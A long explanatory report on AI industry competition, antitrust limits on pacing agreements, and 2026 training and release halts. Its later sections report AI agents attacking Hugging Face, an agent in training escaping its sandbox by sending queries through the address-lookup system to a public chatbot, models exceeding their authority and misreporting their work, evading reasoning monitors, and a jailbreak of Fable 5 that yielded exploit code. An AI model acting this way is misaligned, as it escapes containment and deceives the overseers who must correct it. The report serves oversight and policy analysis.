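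The price of a fixed level of quality has fallen steeply. Epoch AI estimated in March 2025 that the price of matching a given test score was falling by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the task, with a median of 50. A customer that always wants a recent model sees much less of this decline. OpenAI will shut down several older models on 11 December 2026, and TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) lists the prices of their recommended replacements. The table applies those prices to a business that sends 10 million tokens a day and receives 2 million.

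| Retiring model | Daily cost | Recommended replacement | Daily cost | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | $32.50 | GPT-6.2 Sol | $40.00 | +23% |
| GPT-5 mini | $6.50 | GPT-6.1 Terra | $20.00 | +208% |
| GPT-5 nano | $1.30 | GPT-6 Luna | $2.00 | +54% |
| o3 | $36.00 | GPT-6.2 Sol | $40.00 | +11% |

The replacements are more capable, and a business that used GPT-5 mini for simple work might manage with Luna at $2 a day. The cost of a finished task could also change by a different proportion than the price per token, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same job. Still, these prices, though from only one company, suggest that OpenAI competes more by improving its models than by making them cheaper.

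The shutdown also gives customers a good opportunity to try a rival, because they have to test their software again even if they stay with OpenAI. Customised versions of the old models stop working on the same day, and some settings differ in the new ones.

Rivalry among the existing five developers is weak evidence of whether a sixth could afford the chips to join them. Even the established developers depend on a few chip and cloud suppliers, and some depend on each other. Anthropic reportedly pays SpaceX, which owns another developer, $1.25 billion a month ($15 billion a year) for computing power, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, a French article that draws on TechCrunch.

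### What customers reward

Customers notice high prices, wrong answers and outages, but they have much less reason to pay to protect strangers. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $10 million a year and prevents expected losses of $2 million to its customers and $50 million to other people. The safeguard is worth having, but customers would pay at most $2 million extra for it, so a developer that adopts it ends up at least $8 million worse off than a rival that doesn't. A company with comfortable profits could absorb that loss out of conscience, but fiercer competition leaves less profit to cover it.

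Car inspections in New York State show how this can happen. Private garages there test cars' emissions, and drivers choose which garage to use. Victor Bennett and colleagues examined 28 million of these tests in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013). Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates, and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. The garages competed by giving drivers the passes they wanted, at the expense of everyone who breathed the air. The study did not assign competitors at random, so other differences between neighbourhoods could explain part of the pattern.

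Similar pressure may have affected OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack, when executives reportedly put speed ahead of a warning about poor monitoring. An article in Lawfare argues that competition already gives AI developers an incentive to cut corners on safety. Amodei calls this a "race to the bottom" and says Anthropic has tried to start a "race to the top" instead, in which companies compete to be safe as well as useful.

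Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a race for market share and investors' money is likely to produce the worst outcomes. But he points out that Anthropic is winning that race. It has had two consecutive profitable quarters and is preparing to list on the stock market. He concludes that Amodei should not set the race's speed.

The main argument for continued competition is that a monopoly would be worse. A sole supplier of the best AI could raise its prices, refuse to serve its critics and dictate terms to governments. Employees who objected would have no comparable laboratory to join. Rivals can also examine each other's products with more expertise than most outsiders have. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests that each had run on the other's models.

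This is a strong argument for having several developers, but it doesn't show that competition is a sufficient safeguard. The victims of a cyberattack by an AI system can't avoid the harm by switching developers, so they need an audit, a law or a court to protect them however many developers there are.

Anthropic has given an evaluator more freedom than any other developer has, and its sales have grown very quickly, but it is unclear whether buyers are rewarding audited safety. Karpf was already describing Anthropic's success in September, a month before METR received its employee-level access. Buyers may have valued Anthropic's general reputation for care, or simply liked how well Claude writes code. Separating these explanations would require comparing similar customers who did and did not know about an audit.

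Insurers could reward audits more directly by lowering premiums. If an audit costs $200,000 and reduces a developer's premium by $300,000, the developer gains from it even if no customer reads the result. However, the Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related losses from policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusion at the time. A start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combines insurance with audits against its own standard, mainly for businesses that sell AI agents. Frontier developers are much harder to insure because one accident could cause larger losses than any insurer could cover. And insurers have a financial reason to prevent harm to strangers only when the law would make their client pay for it.

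### Selling to competitors

The leading developers all sell access to their models, but their terms restrict what customers may build. In 2025, OpenAI's terms forbade customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, and Anthropic and Google had similar rules. The main target is distillation, in which a company sends a model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, avoiding much of the cost of the original research.

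Developers have legitimate reasons to object to copying. They paid for the research, and the copy may lack the original's safeguards. But the same rule stops paying customers from using the cheapest way to become rivals. A software company that trains a small model for its own product may not know whether that counts as competing. Developers also trained their own models on vast amounts of other people's writing, often without asking, which makes their complaint somewhat less sympathetic.

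OpenAI, Anthropic and Google work together to enforce these rules. They share information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect distillation that breaks their terms, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026).

Anthropic went further in 2025 and twice cut off access to Claude. In June, while OpenAI was reportedly arranging to buy Windsurf, a coding tool that offered several developers' models, Anthropic removed most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than five days' notice. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan told TechCrunch that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to reserve it for long-term customers. OpenAI's purchase fell through, and Windsurf regained access after another company, Cognition, bought it in July.

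In August 2025, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude. It told Wired that OpenAI's technical staff had broken Anthropic's terms by using its programming tool, Claude Code, before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that testing rivals' systems was normal in the industry and that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's models. Anthropic said it would continue to give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety tests. Without that exception, a rule against competing use could stop the people best able to find a model's faults from looking for them.

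### OpenAI and Cursor

A larger dispute began when SpaceX bought Cursor, a coding tool that had become popular partly because programmers could choose among models from many developers. SpaceX announced the $60 billion deal in June 2026 and completed it in August, according to *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (The Indian Express, 2026). On 28 August, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would provide no new models before then.

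OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says the company could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, for two reasons. OpenAI said that Twitter, now part of SpaceX, had broken a contract with it after Musk took over, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI broke OpenAI's terms of service. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* says the admission concerned distillation. OpenAI also cited its responsibility for how people would use Astra. Its contract let it cancel only within a limited time after a change of owner, so it had to decide before seeing how SpaceX behaved.

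Cursor's co-founder, Michael Truell, replied that Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". He also said that OpenAI's models served only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic. The damage to Cursor would therefore have been limited, but a programmer used to working with those models would still have had to change her tool or her model.

By contrast, Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor, Engadget reports, even though a direct competitor now owned the tool. Anthropic had cut off Windsurf a year earlier in what looked like the same situation. It may have acted differently this time partly because it depends on SpaceX's data centres, which gives it good reason to be generous towards this rival. It may also have had more capacity to spare than in 2025.

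OpenAI dropped the cutoff before it took effect, as Constantin (2026) describes in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*. It extended access on 12 November without setting a new deadline, and on 2 December it announced an agreement with SpaceX. Users of Grok Build, Cursor's new name, will get OpenAI's GPT-6 models, including Astra, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). OpenAI says the deal includes stronger protections on the use of its models and their output, but neither company has published the details.

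If those protections are as strong as OpenAI says, its original worry was real and a better contract was enough to deal with it. TechCrunch also suggested commercial motives, which Clubic presents as guesses. OpenAI may want more revenue before its stock-market listing, and SpaceX may want OpenAI as a data-centre customer. In either case, customers kept their choice because two rivals saw a benefit in making a deal that neither had a duty to offer.

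### Partnerships and purchases

Access to computing power can create a similar dependence. In January 2025, Federal Trade Commission staff reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. In return for their money, the cloud companies received equity, shares of revenue, and some rights to exclusivity or to be consulted on decisions. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services.

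The staff warned that the partnerships could make it harder for other developers to get computing power and skilled engineers, raise the cost to OpenAI and Anthropic of moving to another cloud, and give the investors technical and business information that other companies could not get. The last danger is especially awkward for Anthropic and Google, because Google is Anthropic's investor, supplier and competitor.

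The report was not binding, but negotiations have since loosened some of the ties. In October 2025, Microsoft gave up its right to be asked first when OpenAI wanted more computing power, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. OpenAI can now use more suppliers, although so large a purchase still ties it to Microsoft. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority had decided in March 2025 that the partnership did not qualify for a merger investigation.

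American officials are now looking at Nvidia, which agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for about $12.93 billion. Developers publish and download millions of open-weight models on Hugging Face. Roughly $11.9 billion would go to its investors, and up to about $1 billion would be used to encourage employees to stay, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest In $12.9 Billion Hugging Face*.

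The Department of Justice has asked whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to sources cited in *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* (Reuters, published by NDTV). Nvidia would gain little by keeping open-weight models from the public, because people who run them need chips. It would gain more by making the models easier to use on its own chips than on AMD's or Google's. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has promised that Hugging Face will stay open to all chips and clouds. Unless the government makes that promise a condition of the purchase, it resembles level 1 on the scale of acceptance.

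The department's wider investigation of Nvidia began under President Biden. Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?* reports that officials have explored whether Nvidia unfairly offered more AI chips to customers that also bought its networking equipment and processors based on technology from Groq, a chip start-up. While chips are scarce, such an offer would be hard to refuse, and rival makers of networking equipment could lose sales even if their products were better. The inquiry may end without action.

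The purchase could also affect audits. Anthropic has discussed evaluation work with Hugging Face, and Nvidia both supplies Anthropic and invests in it. After the sale, which Nvidia expects to complete in the first half of 2027, Hugging Face's owner would have a financial interest in the subject of any evaluation it did of Anthropic.

### When rivals may agree to slow down

If competition pushes developers to take risks, they could agree to take fewer. After the attack on Hugging Face, Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But competition law exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce. Felstead (2026) warned in June, before the attack, that competition law might prevent even a coordinated and verified pause.

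The main American rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without asking whether they did any good. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation.

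A safety motive may not protect AI companies from antitrust law if they agree to limit competition. In the 1970s, the National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978, holding that the Sherman Act rests on the assumption that competition is good, so defendants cannot argue that competition itself is the danger. The engineers' defence is very close to the argument that a race between AI companies is unsafe.

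Developers can cooperate in many ways without raising this problem. The table shows how American law would probably treat several kinds of conduct, though the details of a real arrangement could change the answer.

| What the companies do | Likely legal position |
|---|---|
| Exchange technical details of an attack or fault | Usually lawful; a 2014 government statement covers cyber threats |
| Do safety research together or write a common test | Courts usually weigh harms against benefits |
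| Pause independently after seeing a rival pause | Lawful if there is no agreement |
| Jointly ask Congress for a law that slows them all | Generally protected, even if the law would reduce competition |
| Agree on a maximum rate of progress or a common release date | Serious risk of breaking the law |
| Obey a limit set by statute | Lawful |

It can be hard to distinguish pausing independently from pausing by agreement. In 1993, the Supreme Court said that companies in a concentrated industry do not break the law merely by watching each other and setting similar prices. The same reasoning should protect a developer that sees a rival pause and decides to pause too. But a chief executive who announces that his company will slow down if the others do comes close to inviting an agreement, and private plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' talk of "pacing".

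European law works somewhat differently. *Artificial Intelligence & Antitrust*, a 2021 article in the Yale Journal of Law & Technology, examines cooperation on AI safety under Article 101 of the EU's main treaty. Article 101 prohibits agreements that restrict competition but exempts some beneficial ones. Exempt agreements must improve production or technical progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict no more than necessary and leave substantial competition. A shared safety test could meet these conditions fairly easily, but a general limit on progress would have difficulty meeting the first.

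### Waivers, guidance and state supervision

Amodei asked the American government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The companies may have wanted more. In October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Amodei's waiver would let engineers compare dangerous incidents, whereas the broader exemption would also cover agreements, so executives could decide how fast the industry moves.

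Not every developer thinks safety talks between labs need an antitrust waiver. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already been working together on safety for several weeks without one, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Officials from both parties have taken a similar view. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, as saying that antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, invited any frontier lab with a concern to discuss it with him.

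A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which officials say whether they would challenge a plan, or ask the Federal Trade Commission for an advisory opinion. According to an article in Just Security, both often take months, which is too slow when companies face an urgent danger. The two agencies have also withdrawn their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act partially protects joint research that companies register with the government, but according to the article, informal work on AI safety will rarely fit its procedure.

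New agency guidance could fix much of this without a new law. Most of the antitrust specialists consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) resisted a formal exemption but saw value in guidance. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another feared that if officials accepted safety as an excuse for reducing competition, other industries would offer their own excuses. Guidance would work well for exchanging technical warnings, since the 2014 statement on cyber threats already provides a model. But it could not legalize an unlawful limit on progress, and private plaintiffs could still sue.

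Congress could go further and create a safe harbour, a defined set of activities that the law protects. Lawfare suggests copying the antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyber threats. A state could also try to protect an agreement. Federal antitrust law generally lets states replace competition with regulation if they declare that policy clearly and actively supervise the private companies involved. In 2015, the Supreme Court refused this protection to North Carolina's dental board, which practising dentists controlled, because the state did not supervise its campaign against cheaper teeth-whitening services. A pacing board of AI executives would probably be denied protection for the same reason, unless officials could reject its decisions.

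### Would a safety agreement shield a cartel?

An agreement to slow down could be very profitable even if the developers never discussed prices. Suppose each developer spends $10 billion on a new model every six months and takes in $15 billion from it before the next one replaces it, for an annual profit of $10 billion. If all the developers agree to wait a year between models, and customers keep paying at the same rate, each still takes in $30 billion a year but spends only $10 billion. Its annual profit doubles to $20 billion, while customers get new models half as often.

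Andrew Ferguson, the Federal Trade Commission's chairman, said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Aidan Gomez, who co-founded the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". He competes with those companies, so he has an interest in the outcome, but a cartel would also hurt competitors like him. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose an interim way to organise safety talks. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that heavy rules would crush start-ups and suggests that open models may be the greatest long-term threat to companies such as Anthropic.

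As with audit rules, the effect on smaller companies depends on which companies the limit covers. If only the leaders had to slow down, smaller companies and makers of open-weight models would have time to catch up. The critics' case is weaker still if a government sets the limit, lets newcomers join on equal terms and makes it expire unless officials renew it.

An exemption would also help only if the companies wanted to slow down together. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which the outcome of a two-player race depends on the gap between the players, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and doubt about whether the prize exists. In some conditions both players would pause anyway, and in others both would race regardless of what the law allowed. Sometimes the leader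 would pause while the other player raced to catch up. Permission to make an agreement matters most in the remaining case, where both would prefer to pause but each fears that the other will cheat.

Even then, they would have to detect cheating. From outside, a data centre training a more powerful model looks much like one answering users' questions. Embedded evaluators could tell the difference, but a cartel also needs to catch members that break its rules, as George Stigler showed in *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964). An evaluator that worked at several developers could also unintentionally reveal one company's plans to another. If METR ever checks a speed limit at both Anthropic and OpenAI, it would be safer to tell each company only whether the other has complied, and to give the measurements to a government that can punish collusion.

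## Do developers halt or withdraw a system, and who decides when it resumes?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped training, held models back or cut off access to them, although no agreement on pacing bound developers. In nearly every case, the company itself decided to stop and later decided it was safe to resume. This shows some willingness to stop, but it doesn't show that either company would let anyone else stop it.

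### What a company can switch off

A developer can disable a closed model for everyone, replace it with an older version or suspend a single customer's account. It can also pause training and later resume from the last saved checkpoint, losing little except time. OpenAI says it now needs at most 35 seconds after an order to stop a research workload from producing further output, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if researchers designed an experiment without an off switch.

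A developer cannot recall an open-weight model after release or a closed model's weights after they are stolen. Stopping an agent also doesn't retrieve data it has already taken. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that, by late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The pauses described below could prevent more such incidents but could not undo those that have already happened.

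Users who depend on a model can make it hard to withdraw, even when doing so is technically simple. In April 2025 OpenAI took only days to reverse an update that had made GPT-4o, for a long time the main model in ChatGPT, flatter its users, and few people objected. On 7 August it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users had built their working habits around GPT-4o, and some had grown emotionally attached to it. They protested, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. Altman admitted that suddenly removing models people depended on had been a mistake. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when by its count only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

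OpenAI had not presented the August removal as a safety measure, so it could reverse it without contradicting itself. A model that was both dangerous and popular would be a much harder case. Its users would object loudly and immediately to losing it, while the people it might harm probably wouldn't know they were at risk.

### The halts of 2026

The table lists the main halts. A dash marks a term that remains unclear.

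| Halt | Trigger | Who decided to stop | What stopped | How long | Who decides on resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | A reported way round Fable 5's safeguards | US government, for foreign nationals; Anthropic extended it to everyone | Customers' access | 12 June to 1 July | US government |
| OpenAI's training, summer | Attack on Hugging Face; signs that Astra had critical cyber abilities | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models meant for release | Two weeks | OpenAI |
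| OpenAI's largest planned training run, summer | The same | OpenAI | The run | Until 28 August | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's tests and training, summer | Probably break-ins by Claude models during tests | Anthropic | External cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks | — |
| OpenAI's training, September | An agent in training reached the internet | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Up to 11 days | OpenAI |
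| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | The model did not stay reliably within its authority | OpenAI | A release planned for October | Permanent; GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's next model, November | A wish for better security and alignment | Anthropic | The start of pre-training | At least six weeks, to January | Anthropic |

The table probably misses some shorter halts. Outsiders know of one such halt only because OpenAI chose to write about it. The company says it paused internal access to a model that could work alone for very long periods, after staff saw unwanted behaviour that existing tests had not caught. It then wrote new tests, strengthened the safeguards and restored access.

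### OpenAI checks its own repairs

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on tasks that let them execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that on 6 August the company also concluded it could not rule out critical cyber abilities in Astra, which was then unreleased. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning and said that the company's largest planned run remained on hold.

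Fortune (2026) described this as the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of AI development over safety. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring would use roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the administration that it would delay Astra (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). That notice does not show that OpenAI needed the government's permission to end the delay. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company restarted the large run on 28 August, once its new safety and security requirements were in place.

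Those requirements were meant partly to ensure that no single compromised workload or service could give an agent unauthorised access to the internet. On 20 September, 23 days after the restart, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs reached the internet through a single gap. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the agent was supposed to identify the author of a blog post using only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it discovered that the system for looking up internet addresses could still connect to the outside, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. It tested the route by asking for the capital of France, then sent 18 more questions.

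The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff were unsure whether it was supposed to. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. In August, OpenAI had said that after a highest-priority alert, staff should pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If this alert had that priority, they took about five times as long. The 35-second switch would have saved little of that time, because most of the delay came before anyone gave the order.

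OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It decided not to resume until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and carried out further attacks on its own defences. It also abandoned the model that had got out, although the training had already penalised the behaviour correctly.

In the tests that followed, teams of OpenAI's agents escaped from their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the incident. According to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said its tests had revealed no escape route that was both easy for agents to use and hidden from its monitoring. This does not rule out routes that are hard to use or visible to its monitoring.

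OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research had published the summary of their earlier review of OpenAI's monitoring. One flaw they found could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

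OpenAI deserves some credit. It disclosed an embarrassing failure, stopped valuable work and discarded a model. But it had judged in August that its defences were good enough to restart its largest run, and an agent got through them within a month. No outsider is known to have approved the second restart. An evaluator with the right to examine the repairs first might also have missed the gap, but the decision would not have rested entirely with the company that wanted to resume.

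### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

In late September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). This is some of the best evidence that a developer will give up a valuable release over safety. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait, because an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports its work is a poor product, and business customers would have noticed.

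OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months later. Its safety document, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says that it performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. That sounds close to one of the faults that led OpenAI to scrap GPT-6.1, but because the document compares the new model with GPT-6, readers can't tell whether it was better or worse than GPT-6.1. The document also says that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

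OpenAI alone decided that one model fell short and the other did not. Under OpenAI's April 2025 safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the group "may" review decisions about moving a model from research to internal use and then to the public, which is weaker than "must".

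A company that keeps a model from the public may still use it internally. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), a Brazilian summary of an Axios report, says that some unreleased models had become more capable and harder to control, and that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had discussed keeping future frontier models inside the laboratories or stopping the training of more advanced ones. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a system inside the company does not remove the risk. One kind of risk could even increase if the company built its next model with the help of one it considered too dangerous to sell.

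### Anthropic waits until January

In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said that over the summer it had stopped its external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

Anthropic's November decision was more unusual because it delayed a model before training had begun. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had moved the start of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. The company is moving more than 100 technical employees to alignment and other safety work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Twenty-five days earlier,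 METR had published its finding that Anthropic might already have crossed its own threshold for AI research, but it is unclear whether this influenced the decision.

Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period before it uses any new frontier model to build later ones. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) notes that Amodei himself recommends 60–90 days. For a company that produced a frontier model every six months, 14 days would be about 8% of the cycle and 90 days about half. The 14-day wait gives staff some time to notice problems, but it will hardly slow a company whose models already speed up its research.

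The delay also doesn't cover smaller-scale research, which will make up for some of the lost time, as Amodei acknowledges in a note that UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes. He says Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic makes that decision, though METR's staff inside the company may be able to tell the public whether they agree with it.

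### The order against Claude Fable 5

Only one of the halts in the table was ordered by someone outside the company. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Three days later, a US government directive applied export controls to both. It barred all foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the directive did not explain the national security concern in any detail.

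The government had asked for less than a complete shutdown, but Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available. The law firm Steptoe concluded that a business should not let anything critical depend on a single model. Few customers could have come to depend on Fable 5 within three days of its launch, and a similar order a year later would probably harm customers far more.

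The dispute was over a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic. They had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was routine defensive work. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could produce the exploit. If Anthropic is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep this particular ability from attackers. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, and the government may have worried about what else the method could unlock.

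The administration blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A former official told the channel that the controls would be hard to remove if the company kept dismissing the government's concerns.

After initially dismissing the concerns, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming work more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important models, faster warnings about ways round its safeguards, and computing power for joint research. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Customers got Fable 5 back the next day. The Commerce Department dropped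 its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to the security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

On the scale of acceptance, this was control at level 4, because Anthropic could not lawfully end it alone. It was also rather crude, because the government used a law about foreigners' access to technology although the reported fault was the same whoever exploited it. Fortune (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, which could mean much more than safety. A government that can withdraw a product on undisclosed grounds can also use that power to punish a company it dislikes or win concessions from it. The German broadcaster DW also mentions a request to OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, so Anthropic was not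 the only developer under pressure.

### Stopping, and letting others stop you

All the halts in the table except Fable 5's are at level 1 for reversible control. The companies kept their promises to stop if they saw a danger, but nobody outside the companies could have ordered or extended those halts.

Anthropic has said that it would accept more outside control. When it objected to the June order, it also wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". In November, Amodei proposed a federal law that would require developers to assess risks before each new training run and before internal use, and would let a regulator ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous. These positions are consistent with the June objection, which was about the evidence and the procedure. But a company could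 support regulation in principle and still object to every order it received. A better test would come if a regulator applied a published standard, showed its evidence and blocked one of Anthropic's most profitable models.

OpenAI's reply to Amodei's proposals was less specific about who would have the power to stop a company. Within hours, Altman and Greg Brockman called for flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human intelligence. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had said in August that the industry should start building tools to coordinate the pace of development across laboratories and countries. Both ideas accept limits in principle, but how strongly they would bind OpenAI depends on who measures the intelligence or the pace, and on what the measurer can do when a company exceeds the limit.

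### Promises to pause, and how they changed

A written promise to pause could make these voluntary halts more dependable if the company can't easily rewrite it. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, committed it to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to train them outpaced its safety procedures. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on roadmaps that set safety goals and on the Risk Reports that METR has reviewed.

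Anthropic's reason, as co-founder Jared Kaplan told TIME, was that it would not help anyone if the company stopped training while its competitors raced ahead. Armstrong and colleagues' racing model, in which only a team with a lead can take many precautions and still win, supports part of this argument. But the new condition may seldom apply. In October, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could have claimed a significant lead on the Artificial Analysis index. Anthropic also decides for itself whether it has a significant lead.

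Both companies paused something within six months, so Transformer's headline on the change, "The end of voluntary pauses", was too gloomy. A warning from Chris Painter, METR's policy director, has held up better. He told TIME that without fixed thresholds the danger might rise slowly and never reach a point that set off an alarm. When METR and Anthropic disagreed in the autumn over whether the company had crossed its research threshold, no automatic halt followed, and Anthropic kept training until it chose to wait.

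OpenAI made a different exception when it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, saying that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The reasoning is that a safeguard does less good once a rival releases the same dangerous ability without it.

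This is a fair point about a single ability, but such exceptions can spread. Suppose one careless company releases a model that helps people write computer viruses. A second company relaxes its safeguards because the ability is already available, and a third then cites both. Each step adds little risk compared with the one before, but by the end no careful supplier is left. OpenAI's conditions make this less likely, though OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

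eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework again, but in November the company still used the framework's thresholds to assess GPT-6.2 Astra. The new rules may be stricter. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document their safety before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, ideally with a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence like those used for aircraft and nuclear power. OpenAI is right to call this an aim it is working towards, because its safety case for the run that went wrong on 20 September had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet.

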